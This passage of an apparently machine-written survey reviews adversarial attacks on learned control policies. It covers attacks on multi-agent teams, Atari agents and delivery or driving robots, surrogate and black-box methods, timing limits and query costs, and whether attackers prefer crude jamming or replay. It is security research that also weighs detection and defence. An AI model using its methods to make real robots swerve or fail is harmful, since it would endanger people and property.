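The attacks exploit the victim teams' need to cooperate. Suppose two robots must trap a moving target between them. If one sees the target slightly too far to the left and the other sees it slightly too far forward, they may never close in on the same spot. The attacker can cause this disagreement without knowing how either robot would respond.

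The reading attack, Misalign, measures disagreement with a neural network *f*. During a quiet period, the attacker collects observations and trains *f* to predict each agent's observation from everyone else's. Let oᵢ be what agent *i* sees and o₋ᵢ what the other agents see. The average error for *n* agents is

L(o) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖².

The error is low when the agents have a consistent picture of the world. The attacker then freezes the network and looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises L(o + δ). For each new set of observations, the attacker takes ten steps of ε/10, each in the direction that raises the error.

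The blind attack, Hadamard, cannot respond to anything, so it uses a pattern that should cause disagreement whatever the agents see. Each agent gets a list of pluses and minuses of size ε, and the lists of any two agents are perpendicular to each other. With three agents, four numbers per observation and a budget of 0.1, the perturbations could be:

| | First number | Second number | Third number | Fourth number |
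|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Agent 2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Agent 3 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The rows come from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of pluses and minuses in which multiplying any two rows entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. Any two agents therefore get the same push on two of their numbers and opposite pushes on the other two. Pushing every pair of agents in fully opposite directions would separate them more, but that is impossible with more than two agents. The method builds these tables only in sizes that are powers of two, so it leaves some of the numbers in longer observations unchanged.

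The team tested both attacks on 22 tasks: ten in which players gather food on a grid, six in which robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and six StarCraft battles. They compared them with a white-box attack, an imitation attack and several types of random noise. The imitation attack trains a surrogate on observation–action pairs, so the attacker must observe more than Misalign requires. For the noise, they reported the most damaging type at each budget.

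In six of the ten food-gathering tasks, Misalign or Hadamard did at least as much damage as the imitation attack. In the warehouse, blind attacks often matched the imitation attack too, and they consistently beat random noise. Hadamard did at least as well as Misalign in the food-gathering tasks where agents saw only the squares around them. Andam and colleagues attribute this to the prediction network, which has little to learn from when the agents' views barely overlap.

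In StarCraft, by contrast, Misalign beat the imitation attack at many budgets in five of the six battles and came close to the white-box attack in two. Hadamard did little better than noise in three battles, including the largest, with 27 agents. Part of the reason may be that random sign patterns are already nearly perpendicular when the observations are long, which leaves little room for improvement. Two random patterns over 256 numbers typically agree on 47 to 53 per cent of them. With only 8 numbers, as in the smaller food-gathering games, the typical range is 32 to 68 per cent. This can't be the full explanation, because Hadamard still won in the warehouse, where observations are up to 351 numbers long. In the battle with ten agents, Hadamard also left 41 of each agent's 105 numbers unchanged, while the noise could change them all.

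Misalign needs little data. The main tests used observations from 5,000 steps, but 1,000 were often enough, and 100,000 brought no consistent improvement. An attacker eavesdropping on a robot that makes ten decisions a second could collect 1,000 steps in less than two minutes.

One further test comes close to measuring how much read access helps an attacker. When an attacker can hit only some of the agents, Misalign picks those whose observations are easiest to predict from the other agents' observations. Andam and colleagues chose targets this way, then attacked them with the blind Hadamard pattern. Compared with choosing targets at random, this lowered the team's return by a further 11.5 per cent of its unattacked level in the food-gathering tasks, and by a little over 6 per cent in the other two groups of tasks. In the best case for the attacker it added 58 per cent, but in a few cases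 it made the attack weaker.

The damage also depends heavily on the budget. In the food-gathering tasks, Misalign changed the time the players needed by between −6 and +34 per cent at a budget of 0.1. At a budget of 0.75, one team took almost four times as long as normal.

These results may not carry over to a single agent. Without teammates, Misalign has no other observations to predict from, and a one-row Hadamard pattern is just a list of pluses and minuses. An attacker could perhaps adapt the idea to one robot by predicting the camera image from the laser scan, but Andam and colleagues did not try this.

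Misalign may also be easy to notice because it looks for the perturbation that makes the observations as inconsistent as possible. An operator could train the same kind of network and raise an alarm whenever the network's error jumps. A small perturbation budget might keep the error below the alarm's threshold, but it would also weaken the attack.

### What each lost signal costs

Inkawhich and colleagues studied single agents and varied what the attacker can observe. They trained agents on four Atari games with two different algorithms, adding random noise during training so that noise alone would not explain the damage. In every setting the attacker reads and alters all the frames, but only in some does it also see the actions, the rewards, or both. None of the attackers can practise in the game.

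An attacker who sees the victim's frames and actions trains an imitator, which predicts what the victim will do in each frame. An attacker who sees the frames and rewards but not the actions trains an assessor, which predicts how many points the victim will collect from then on. With frames alone, the attacker trains a model to predict the next frame. This model has to learn something about the victim's policy, because the next frame depends on what the victim does. In Breakout, for example, the paddle moves left only if the agent chose to move it left. In each case, the attacker computes a perturbation that would disrupt their own model and adds it to the victim's frame.

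| Seen besides the frames | What the attacker trains | Compared with a surrogate trained in the victim's own game |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and rewards | Any of the models below, plus a model for timing | Can save perturbations for important moments, though with worse timing |
| Actions | Imitator | About as strong in all four games |
| Rewards | Assessor | Generally needs a larger budget |
| Nothing | Next-frame predictor | Generally weaker, but about as strong in Breakout |

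Losing access to the game therefore weakens the attack only a little if the attacker can still see the victim's actions, while losing sight of the actions weakens it more. If the attacker can see the actions but not the rewards, the perturbations are as strong as before, but the attacker can no longer tell when they matter most. With both signals, the attacker predicts the outcome of every possible action and attacks only when the outcomes differ a lot, which in Pong is when the ball approaches the paddle. This method worked clearly better than attacking at random moments.

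Breakout is an exception because only the ball and the agent's paddle move, so the next frame depends almost entirely on the current one and the policy. In Seaquest, fish also swim across the screen, and the predictor has to predict their movement too. A street has far more movement that the robot didn't cause, so a next-frame predictor would probably do worse on the delivery robot than on any of the four games.

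Each of the attackers' models trained for 2.5 million iterations on batches from 100,000 recorded frames at a time, with fresh recordings in between. If an iteration is one batch, that comes to roughly 5 million observations, which the delivery robot would need six days of nonstop driving to produce. Andam and colleagues gave their imitation attack 5,000 steps, the same as Misalign. That comparison is fair for an attacker who is short of time, but an eavesdropper with six days of recordings could probably train a much better imitator.

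### Seeing everything except the weights

*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls its attack black-box because the attacker never accesses the victim's weights. The attacker does need states, actions and rewards, and the victim must keep running while the attack is trained. A generator network produces a perturbation for each frame that changes each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. A second network, the shadow critic, learns to estimate how much reward the victim will collect when it receives perturbed frames, and the generator is trained to lower that estimate. A discriminator penalises changes that look unnatural, and a world model supplies imagined frames so that the attacker needs less time in the real environment.

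In a simulated running task, SEBA cut the victim's score from 859 to 1.6, while a standard white-box attack with the same budget cut it to 151. In a walking task, SEBA cut the score from 944 to 36, and the white-box attack cut it to 343. The white-box attack may have done less damage because it tries to disrupt one action at a time, whereas SEBA learns which disruptions ruin the rest of the run. A stronger white-box method beat SEBA in all three Atari games. In Pong, it cut the victim's score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, while SEBA cut it to 3.

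SEBA's generator needs no queries to the victim once it is trained, but training it for the simulated robots takes 160,000 steps in the environment and 800,000 queries to the victim. At ten steps a second, 160,000 steps would be nearly four and a half hours of driving, with the attacker altering the camera image throughout. An operator would probably notice a robot that kept swerving. The remaining queries are even harder to make on a robot in use, because many involve imagined frames. The attacker would have to feed the policy a picture of a street the robot isn't on, and stop the robot from acting on the policy's output.

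Huang, Jin and colleagues describe the black-box attacker as working "purely from external observations of state, action, and reward". An outsider watching a deployed robot can ordinarily see only its actions. Not seeing the reward is a smaller problem, because an attacker who wants the robot to leave the pavement can define their own score and measure it from video. The main obstacle is getting the policy's input, and security research includes a few examples of who might obtain it.

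A robot may send some of its observations to its manufacturer automatically. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) found that a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, sends its joint positions and orientation to the manufacturer's servers every 300 seconds. The measured traffic hardly supports the paper's conclusion that remote operators could follow the robot almost in real time. In ten minutes, the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, or about 300 bytes a second, which is far too little for useful video. A walking policy that acts every 20 milliseconds would process 15,000 observations between two reports. Someone who broke into the server could learn where the robot was and how it was standing, but could not compute a perturbation for its next step.

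Outsiders can sometimes get live video from a robot. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a game controller and extracted the security token that identified him as its owner. The company's servers accepted the token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, and he could open their live camera feeds. If the robots used a learned policy, a leak like this would give an attacker enough recordings to train Inkawhich and colleagues' next-frame predictor. The attacker would probably receive the video late and compressed, without readings from the robots' internal sensors.

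Physical access can reveal much more. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a platform whose internal router reportedly gives a network address to any device that connects to it. The robot's software often runs without authentication by default, so anyone who plugs in might read its data flows and reach its controls at once. Those data flows could include the observation–action pairs needed to train an imitator, and the same network carries the policy's input. The survey also finds that security varies widely between manufacturers, and names Boston Dynamics' Spot as the usual benchmark.

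The attacker best placed to run SEBA is someone who can buy an identical robot running the same policy. They can feed it altered frames for as many hours as necessary and score the results without the target's operator noticing. But the attacker's generator takes the current frame as its input, so using it on someone else's robot still requires reading and rewriting that robot's camera feed as it drives.

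## How much time the attacker has

An attacker who intercepts the delivery robot's camera feed has to read each frame, compute a perturbation and pass on the altered frame before the policy needs it. If T is the control period, this means

t(read) + t(compute) + t(deliver) ≤ T − t(policy),

where t(policy) is the time the victim takes to turn an input into an action. Tekgul and Marchal set the limit this way for Atari games. At 60 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds. The policy uses up to 1 millisecond of that, so the attacker has about 16. For simulated walking robots, the attacker has just under 8. The robot of Lee and colleagues would allow at most 20 milliseconds for an attack on its leg control and 100 for one on its navigation, and controllers in mobile networks work in cycles of 10 milliseconds to 1 second.

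An interceptor can gain a little time by holding a frame back and delivering it late. The policy then acts on a slightly old picture, and the attacker risks the robot's software dropping the frame or stopping the robot. Someone standing on the pavement with a projector or a transmitter can't delay a frame. By the time they have seen the scene, the robot has seen it too, so their perturbation can only affect an observation they haven't seen yet.

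The effect of the attack delay depends on how the robot is moving. If the delay is 100 milliseconds, a robot driving straight at 1.7 metres per second covers 17 centimetres in that time, and a lamp post 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side shifts by less than one column of pixels in its image. If the robot is turning at 30 degrees per second, the whole image shifts by about 9 columns (assuming a 90-degree field of view), and a finely detailed pattern computed for the old view no longer fits. Robots turn at junctions, where an attacker would most like to mislead them.

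### Aiming at input that has not arrived

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, put the constraint into a formula. If *x*(t) is the input at time *t* and *d* is the delay in time steps, the perturbation is

δ(t) = g(x(1), …, x(t − d − 1)) for t > d + 1,

and zero before that. Take a camera that records a frame every 50 milliseconds and an attacker who needs 120. A perturbation computed from frame 7 is ready just before frame 10 arrives, so *d* is 2, and the attacker has to guess what changed in between.

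The formula implies a trade-off. The longer the attacker waits, the more of the recording they have seen, but the less of it they can still change. Gong and colleagues dealt with this by updating the plan continuously as data came in.

They tested the idea on a program that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "left", in one-second recordings. The attacker adds five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, and only chooses when to play them. A search that had the whole recording and could put the bursts anywhere changed the recognised word in up to 90.5 per cent of cases. It tries hundreds of placements on the victim for each recording, so it is too slow to use while someone is speaking. The team therefore ran it beforehand on more than 20,000 recordings and trained a neural network to imitate its choices using only the part of a recording heard so far. This network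 succeeded in at most 43.5 per cent of cases, at the loudest setting, and in up to 42.2 per cent on recordings that the victim hadn't trained on. Both success rates were clearly higher than those of random noise.

In one recording, the network's plan kept changing until half of the speech had played, and by then it had used three of its five bursts. But the gap between 43.5 and 90.5 per cent probably overstates how much the attack loses by acting before the full recording has played. Even with the full recording, the network's timing differed from the slow search's by 0.109 seconds on average, compared with 0.114 seconds in live use. Most of the error therefore came from the network imitating the search imperfectly, which better training might reduce.

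Preparing the attack would also have required sending the victim some 15 million queries, at roughly 750 trials per recording. Gong and colleagues assume that the attacker can send unlimited queries, which is more realistic for an online speech service than for a robot.

The victim in this test is a classifier that takes in one second of sound and gives one answer, which has no effect on the rest of the recording. The delivery robot makes ten navigation decisions in the same second. If the attacker waits half a second, the first five can't be undone. An attacker who attacks early has to predict how the robot will react as well as what the street will look like. Unlike the classifier, though, the robot gives the attacker a new chance at every step.

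### What queries cost

Without the victim's weights, an attacker can find the direction in which to change each input value by trying it out. For input *i*, the attacker runs the victim twice, once with the value raised by a small amount *h* and once with it lowered, and computes

[L(o + h·eᵢ) − L(o − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

Here *L* measures how strongly the victim prefers its current action, and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a one in position *i*. This method, called finite differences, takes 2*n* queries for *n* input values. A typical Atari policy receives four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values, so one perturbation takes 56,448 queries. At 1 millisecond per query, that takes about 56 seconds, during which the game shows almost 3,400 new frames. The attacker could finish 16 queries in the 16.7 milliseconds that a single frame lasts.

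The same calculation for the sidewalk robot of He and colleagues, with 11 colour frames of 352 by 128 pixels, gives nearly 3 million queries and about 50 minutes.

All of this assumes that the attacker can query a copy of the victim at any time. A robot in use takes one observation per step, so at ten decisions a second, 3 million queries would take almost three and a half days of driving. The answers would be useless anyway, because the formula compares two outputs for the same scene, and a moving robot doesn't see the same scene twice. The attacker also needs the scores behind the robot's decisions, since a tiny change to one pixel will hardly ever change the action.

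Xiao and colleagues reduced the number of queries needed. Pixels that matter to a network tend to lie close together, so their method tests some random pixels, then the neighbours of those with a large effect. Full finite differences take 14,112 queries for an 84 by 84 image. The sampling method took about 1,200 in its shortest version and 6,000 in its longest, and did similar damage in a driving game. At 1 millisecond per query, the sampling method still takes about 1.2 to 6 seconds per image.

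They also labelled each of their ten attacks on observations as fast enough for real time or too slow:

| Attack | Needs the weights | Work while the victim runs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | Yes | One gradient per frame | Real-time |
| Full optimisation | Yes | Many gradients per frame | Too slow |
| Trained perturbation network | Yes | One pass through the network per frame | Real-time |
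| Surrogate trained in the same game | No | One gradient on the surrogate per frame | Real-time |
| Surrogate that imitates the victim | No | One gradient on the surrogate per frame | Real-time |
| Finite differences | No | 14,112 queries per image | Too slow |
| Finite differences with sampling | No | About 1,200 to 6,000 queries per image | Too slow |
| One perturbation from early frames, by gradient | Yes | Gradients for the early frames, then none | Real-time |
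| The same, by finite differences | No | 14,112 queries per early frame used, then none | Real-time |
| The same, with sampling | No | About 1,200 to 6,000 queries per early frame used, then none | Real-time |

The last three labels understate the time these attacks need. The attacks collect the first *k* frames of an episode, compute one perturbation from them and add it to every later frame. Tekgul and Marchal timed the gradient version on the game Pong at 5.3 to 7.2 seconds, so they class it as too slow. The attacker has to freeze the game for that long or let about 100 decisions go by before the perturbation is ready. Xiao and colleagues seem to count only the time to add the finished perturbation to each frame, which is almost zero.

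An attacker who doesn't mind missing the first few seconds could accept the delay of the gradient version. The two black-box versions are less realistic. In the driving game, *k* = 60 gave reasonably good results. If the attacker uses only the most important fifth of those 60 frames, finite differences take 12 × 14,112 queries, or almost three minutes at 1 millisecond each. The victim would also have to answer all of these queries, which are about scenes it has already left.

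Attacks through a surrogate avoid these problems, because the attacker can run their own model as often as they like. Hussenot and colleagues first call it infeasible to compute a new gradient at every step in real time, but then treat the one-step attack as usable in their own comparison. Tekgul and Marchal's measurements support the second view, since one gradient step in Pong took 1.8 milliseconds on average, well within the 16-millisecond limit. They had the victim's weights, but a surrogate of the same size would take about as long. For small networks, the time limit therefore rules out attackers who have to query the victim during the run, but not those who already have a good surrogate.

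Modern driving models are much larger than an Atari policy. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacks planners that turn camera images into a path for a car. Computing perturbations pixel by pixel takes about 2 to 5 minutes per recorded drive on one graphics processor, and printed-style patches take 15 to 20 minutes. Such an attacker would have to prepare the perturbation or patch before the car arrives.

### Preparing the perturbation in advance

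An attacker who uses a universal perturbation can do almost all the work before the attack. Tekgul and Marchal first record one episode of the victim's play and keep only the frames in which the choice of action matters a lot. They start with a blank pattern and try it on each of these frames. Whenever the pattern fails to change the victim's action, they compute the smallest addition that would change it, add it to the pattern and trim the result to the allowed size. They repeat this until the pattern works on 95 per cent of the frames or they reach a set number of rounds.

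In Pong, computing the pattern took between 11 and 138 seconds on average, depending on the victim and the type of pattern. Adding the finished pattern to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the one-step attack. With a budget of 0.004 or more, UAP-S, the version with a separate pattern for each position in the stack, cut the victim's score by more than half in every Atari test. At 0.01, all the universal attacks wiped out the victim's performance in eight of the nine combinations of game and training algorithm.

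The 0.027 milliseconds cover only adding two sets of numbers inside one program, not sending the result across a camera link. Tekgul and Marchal also computed the pattern from a copy of the victim's weights. A black-box attacker would have to use a surrogate and hope that the pattern also worked on the victim.

In their survey, Schott and colleagues note that universal perturbations are less effective than ones made for each observation. The difference in effectiveness may be larger on a street than in an Atari game, where frames look much alike. Tekgul and Marchal compared two kinds of universal pattern on a large collection of photographs. An average of gradients, which had worked well in Atari, fooled the classifier on at most 30 per cent of the photographs, while a pattern built up frame by frame reached 78 per cent. A pattern that never changes also gives the defender something fixed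 to look for, and Tekgul and Marchal built a detector for such attacks.

An attacker with a single universal pattern can disrupt the victim but not steer it. To steer it, Hussenot and colleagues' attack, CopyCAT, uses one prepared mask for each action the victim can take. They collected 10,000 observations and used them to compute masks that each make the victim likely to choose a particular action, whatever is on the screen. During the game, the attacker runs their own policy on the current frame and adds the mask for the action that policy chooses.

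To show that this gave them control, the team made a weaker Atari player imitate a stronger one. More than 99 per cent of the victim's actions matched the stronger player's choices, and its score rose to the stronger player's level. Control had to be nearly complete, because with one setting 85 per cent of the actions matched and the score still fell short. An attacker who delivers one mask in seven too late might therefore disrupt the victim without being able to make it behave as the attacker chooses.

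CopyCAT worked consistently at budgets of about 0.04 and above. That is about ten brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so rounding in the camera software would not erase the masks. But the attacker still needs to read the current frame, unless they want the same action every time. CopyCAT also requires a finite list of actions. The delivery robot outputs a speed and a steering angle, so the attacker would have to limit themselves to a few commands, such as "hard left" and "stop", and make a mask for each.

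Hussenot and colleagues tried a black-box version on one game. The attacker trained four surrogates with the victim's own training algorithm, computed 100 candidate masks per action and queried the victim to pick the best. This worked, but less well than the version that uses the victim's weights. The queries all come before the attack, so they don't count against the time limit, but the attacker needs a copy of the victim to query.

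*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) describes two attacks on surgical robots that illustrate the same choice. One computes a perturbation from recorded data and reuses it across observations, while the other uses the policy's weights to optimise a new perturbation at every step while the robot operates.

Preparing false packets in advance also makes them easier to deliver. In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024), the attackers connected a computer to the network between a car's camera and its driver-assistance system. To replace a whole frame, they briefly stopped the camera with a control command, sent packets they had prepared earlier and switched the camera back on. To replace part of a frame, they sent false packets with the right frame number, which had to arrive before the camera's own. If an attacker first had to compute something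 from the current frame, the false packets would probably arrive too late.

Blurring a picture or adding noise takes much less work. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes this kind of interference on the link from the camera to the model, with processing time and frame rate staying near normal.

### Frames already in the victim's memory

A fast attacker still can't change frames that the victim has already stored. Suppose someone begins to attack an Atari agent at frame 100, when the policy's input consists of frames 97 to 100. The attacker can compute the ideal perturbation for all four, but the agent has already stored the first three unperturbed, so only the change to frame 100 reaches the policy. In the weighted-sum example, if the frames count equally, the attack has a quarter of its full effect.

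The 1.8-millisecond figure for the one-step attack doesn't account for this. The attack computes a new perturbation for the whole stack at every decision, so the attacker would have to rewrite the victim's memory each time.

If the attacker continues, every frame in the stack carries a perturbation by frame 103, but three of the four perturbations are out of date because the attacker computed them for earlier inputs and other positions in the stack. Agents receive several frames so that they can detect movement, and the simplest way to do that is to subtract an old frame from a new one, which cancels any pattern that is identical in both. That may be one reason UAP-O, which adds the same pattern to every frame, needed a budget of about 0.006 to work well, while UAP-S did serious damage at 0.004.

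The results for CopyCAT suggest that masking only each incoming frame can be enough to control the victim's actions, at least in Atari games. A one-step attack that Hussenot and colleagues restricted in the same way never got more than about 75 per cent of the victim's actions to match those the attacker wanted in Space Invaders. They computed CopyCAT's masks as if the older frames were clean, but in actual use those frames carry masks for the actions the attacker wanted a moment earlier. The black-box version allows for this by testing each candidate mask with random other masks on the three older frames.

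### Choosing when to strike

An attacker may not want to alter every frame, since each alteration is another chance for the operator to notice. They then have to decide whether to alter each frame as it arrives, and can't go back. In *Online Adversarial Attacks*, Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021) treat this as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one by one and has to accept or reject each on the spot. The attacker may alter *k* inputs in a stream of *n*.

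In the Virtual+ method, the attacker lets the first part of the stream pass without attacking and records the *k* most promising inputs. The attacker then attacks each new input that looks more promising than the weakest on the list, updates the list each time, and stops after *k* attacks. The attacker uses a surrogate model to judge how promising an input is, without querying the victim.

On a collection of small photographs with *k* = 1,000, a one-step attack fooled the victim 85.2 per cent of the time with this method and 59.2 per cent when the attacker chose photographs at random. An attacker who could look through all the photographs and knew the victim's true errors would have reached 86.5 per cent. Against a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks, with *k* = 10, the method raised the success rate from 2.1 to 68.2 per cent. The results for a stronger attack on an ordinary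 digit classifier look wrong, because choosing at random succeeded 67.9 per cent of the time, above the supposed upper bound of 49.6 per cent.

This method reduces the number of perturbations the attacker delivers, but not the computing time. The attacker has to compute the perturbation for an input before judging it, so the work for every frame still has to fit within the deadline.

The victims were also image classifiers that received their inputs in random order, and the method's guarantee depends on that order. With two strikes in a long stream, for example, the attacker can expect at least 42.7 per cent of the value of the two best inputs. A robot's frames don't come in random order. The approach to a junction fills dozens of consecutive frames, and the first successful strike changes what the robot sees afterwards.

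*INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) applies selective timing to a program that forecasts electricity use from a stream of measurements. An attacker with the program's weights targets fewer than 10 per cent of the steps, and the forecast error on those steps grows by a factor of up to 2.42. The attack is meant to strike when the program is confident, but it picks the steps with the widest prediction intervals, which normally indicate uncertainty. Some of the increase in error may therefore come from picking steps that were already hard to forecast.

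Good timing doesn't always help an attacker. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), an attacker learns when to jam a conventional controller that has no neural network. On two simple balancing tasks, it learned to jam immediately and keep going, and it needed no less jamming than one programmed to do the same. Timing made a difference only on a simulated quadrotor, where the learned attacker waited one step, often split its jamming into two blocks and crashed the aircraft every time. A simpler attacker that started immediately needed 2.7 times as much jamming and succeeded in 58 per cent of runs.

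An attacker can also exploit delay by replaying old observations, which requires storing them but not computing a perturbation. *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) attacks a simulated car by replacing either its camera image or its table of speed and route data with the version from a few steps earlier. A second learned policy decides when to strike and which of the two inputs to replace. Against one driving policy, this attack caused more than twice the collision rate of the strongest competing attack, with 17.8 per cent fewer strikes.

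The timing is less realistic than the substitution. Before each decision to strike, the attacker learns which action the car would take on the true input. A simulator can easily supply that, but a real car hasn't acted yet. The attacker would need a copy of the driving policy that finishes before the original does, or would have to use the car's previous action instead.

### Few measurements on running systems

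Few papers, even from 2025 and 2026, measure attack delay against an agent that keeps moving while the attacker computes. *AD²* (2026) describes research on the broader subject of attacks against complete driving systems in closed loop, where each action affects later inputs, as very limited.

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures the attack's latency and tests the attack in closed loop, but separately. If the simulator waits for the attacker, the crash rate is the same whether the computation takes a millisecond or a minute. Fan and colleagues' test on a moving robot comes closer to real-time conditions, but the attack ran on the same workstation as the policy, so reading the observations and delivering the altered ones took almost no time.

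A simulation could include the delay with little extra work. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing reinforcement learning agents, can already feed a policy old observations, hold back its actions and vary its control period. These settings model the victim's own slowness. A researcher could apply the same delay to what the attacker reads and increase it step by step to find the delay at which a computed perturbation stops working.

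## Whether a calculated perturbation beats cruder interference

An attacker who has tapped the delivery robot's camera link may not need to compute anything. Cutting the signal would probably be enough to stop the robot. Examples like this one lead to a general argument:

1. Attackers take the cheapest route to their goal.
2. Anyone who can rewrite an observation can often jam it, replace it, replay old data or command the machine directly.
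3. These cruder methods cost less and usually work just as well.
4. Attackers will therefore rarely choose small, calculated perturbations.

### What attackers are known to do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that attackers prefer simple methods. Most calculated perturbations rely on gradients, which show how a small change to each input value would affect a model's output. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or inputs designed to fool a model in this way. They also obtained data from a security company's deep learning phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team checked a small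 number of the others by hand and found tricks that have been known for decades.

Skilled competitors may also do without gradients. In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't look inside, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the number of queries is a poor guide to how much work an attack takes.

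The phishing sample could miss the attacks most relevant to this question because it consisted of pages that left the detector unsure. A calculated change that made a page look clearly harmless would have kept that page out of the sample. A database of reported incidents also leaves out attacks that nobody recognised. Apruzzese and colleagues' own answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

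Later papers add little direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites the same team for the lack of any confirmed case. It describes simple changes made without knowledge of the model as the most practical attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might try random changes and keep whichever works best.

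All of this concerns filters for web pages, files and network traffic. A fraudster writes the whole phishing page and can try another version with little effort, which favours guesswork. Someone attacking the delivery robot gets few attempts, and people on the street may notice the failures. Calculating a perturbation is also getting easier as researchers such as Tekgul and Marchal publish their code, but the code doesn't give an attacker access to the camera link.

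Defenders may still need to guard against calculated attacks even if they are rare. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) compares an ordinary model with one trained to resist attacks, which is usually less accurate. If all errors are equally harmful, the resistant model is worth having only if it loses less than A × p in accuracy, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that come from attackers. With 95 per cent accuracy and 1 per cent attacks, that is 0.95 percentage points, so Raff and colleagues advise most companies against using the resistant model. But some attacks do far more harm than an ordinary error, such as one that makes a robot steer into traffic. If a successful attack does as much harm as a thousand ordinary errors, then by their equation the resistant model is worth having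 even if it loses almost 9 points of accuracy and only one input in 10,000 is an attack.

### What else write access allows

For someone on the delivery robot's camera link, the options look roughly like this:

| Method | What the attacker needs besides write access | What the robot does | Control over its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the signal | Nothing | Stops, or steers by the last frame | Very little |
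| Add random noise | Nothing | Depends on how well the policy tolerates noise | None |
| Replay old frames | A recording | Steers by an old scene | Some, if the recording suits the purpose |
| Insert a false scene | A rough idea of how the robot reacts to obstacles | Reacts to the false scene | Good |
| Send motor commands | Access to the command link | Whatever the attacker orders | Complete |
| Add a calculated perturbation | The weights or a surrogate, and usually the current frame | Depends on the surrogate | From none to almost complete |

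An intruder on the robot's own computer has all of these options, but other attackers have fewer. Someone with a satellite transmitter can jam or falsify the position reading but can't drive the robot. A program that supplies a data feed may be able to edit records but not issue commands. It would still have the other crude options, since it could withhold records, repeat old ones or invent new ones.

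An attacker who wants a particular action doesn't always need to calculate a perturbation. To make the robot swerve left, an attacker on the camera link could paste a parked scooter into the right half of the picture. The policy would steer around the scooter, as it should, so the attacker doesn't need to know its weights. They could also paint open pavement over a wall to make the robot drive toward it.

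An attacker with that much access benefits from keeping a perturbation small mainly when something rules out large changes. For example, a remote operator may be watching the same video, or the software may reject values that change too abruptly. Whether a calculated perturbation is worth the effort therefore depends heavily on which kinds of tampering get noticed.

### Noise as the first thing to beat

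Random noise is the easiest perturbation to produce within a small budget. In the weighted-sum example, changes with random signs mostly cancel, so a perfect calculated perturbation of *n* inputs is √*n* times as strong as random noise. That factor is 84 for an image of 84 by 84 pixels and 2 for an agent that observes only four numbers.

*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) tests how much of this advantage an outsider can get. The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, training method or settings, and can't practise in its environment. Before the attack, they can only record the observations and actions of 500 episodes. During the attack, they can alter the newest observation but not the frames already in the victim's memory.

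From the recordings, the team trained a sequence-to-sequence model, a type of network originally popular for translation. It takes the earlier actions, the earlier observations and the current observation, and predicts what the victim will do next:

(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₘ) ≈ f(Aₜ₋₁, Sₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where Aₜ₋₁ and Sₜ₋₁ are the recent actions and observations. One version predicts a single action and another predicts ten. The victims played Pong, Space Invaders and CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and observes four numbers.

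| Game | Accuracy for the next action | Accuracy for the next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

The average accuracy is about 90 per cent, though CartPole has only two actions, so a coin toss would be right half the time. The result is still impressive for an attacker who makes no queries.

Zhao and colleagues then used the model as a surrogate to compute perturbations, with either one gradient step or many, and compared them with random noise of the same overall size. In CartPole, the calculated perturbations changed the victim's action more often than noise did. But in all three games, they lowered the score only slightly more than noise, if at all. The results also varied widely between runs, depending on where in the game the attack began.

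Two things may explain why changing more actions didn't lower the victim's score further. Many actions hardly matter, such as a paddle movement in Pong while the ball is far away. The surrogate had also learned only from good play. Zhao and colleagues noticed that their attacks weakened once they had begun, and suspected that the victim was entering situations the surrogate had never seen.

A surrogate can also predict actions well and still be wrong about how individual pixels affect them. In the weighted-sum example with 84 by 84 pixels, the attack would match noise if the surrogate had the right sign for only about 51 per cent of the pixels. Real networks are more complicated, but *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* also found that the one-step attack lost much of its strength without the victim's weights. In CartPole, which has four inputs, noise would compete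 strongly with the attack even if the surrogate were perfect.

Zhao and colleagues rightly concluded that earlier researchers should have compared their attacks with noise. They also wrote that those earlier attacks only marginally outperform noise, but their experiments don't establish this. They tested perturbations computed from an outsider's surrogate model, while many of the earlier attacks used the victim's weights.

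### Later comparisons with noise

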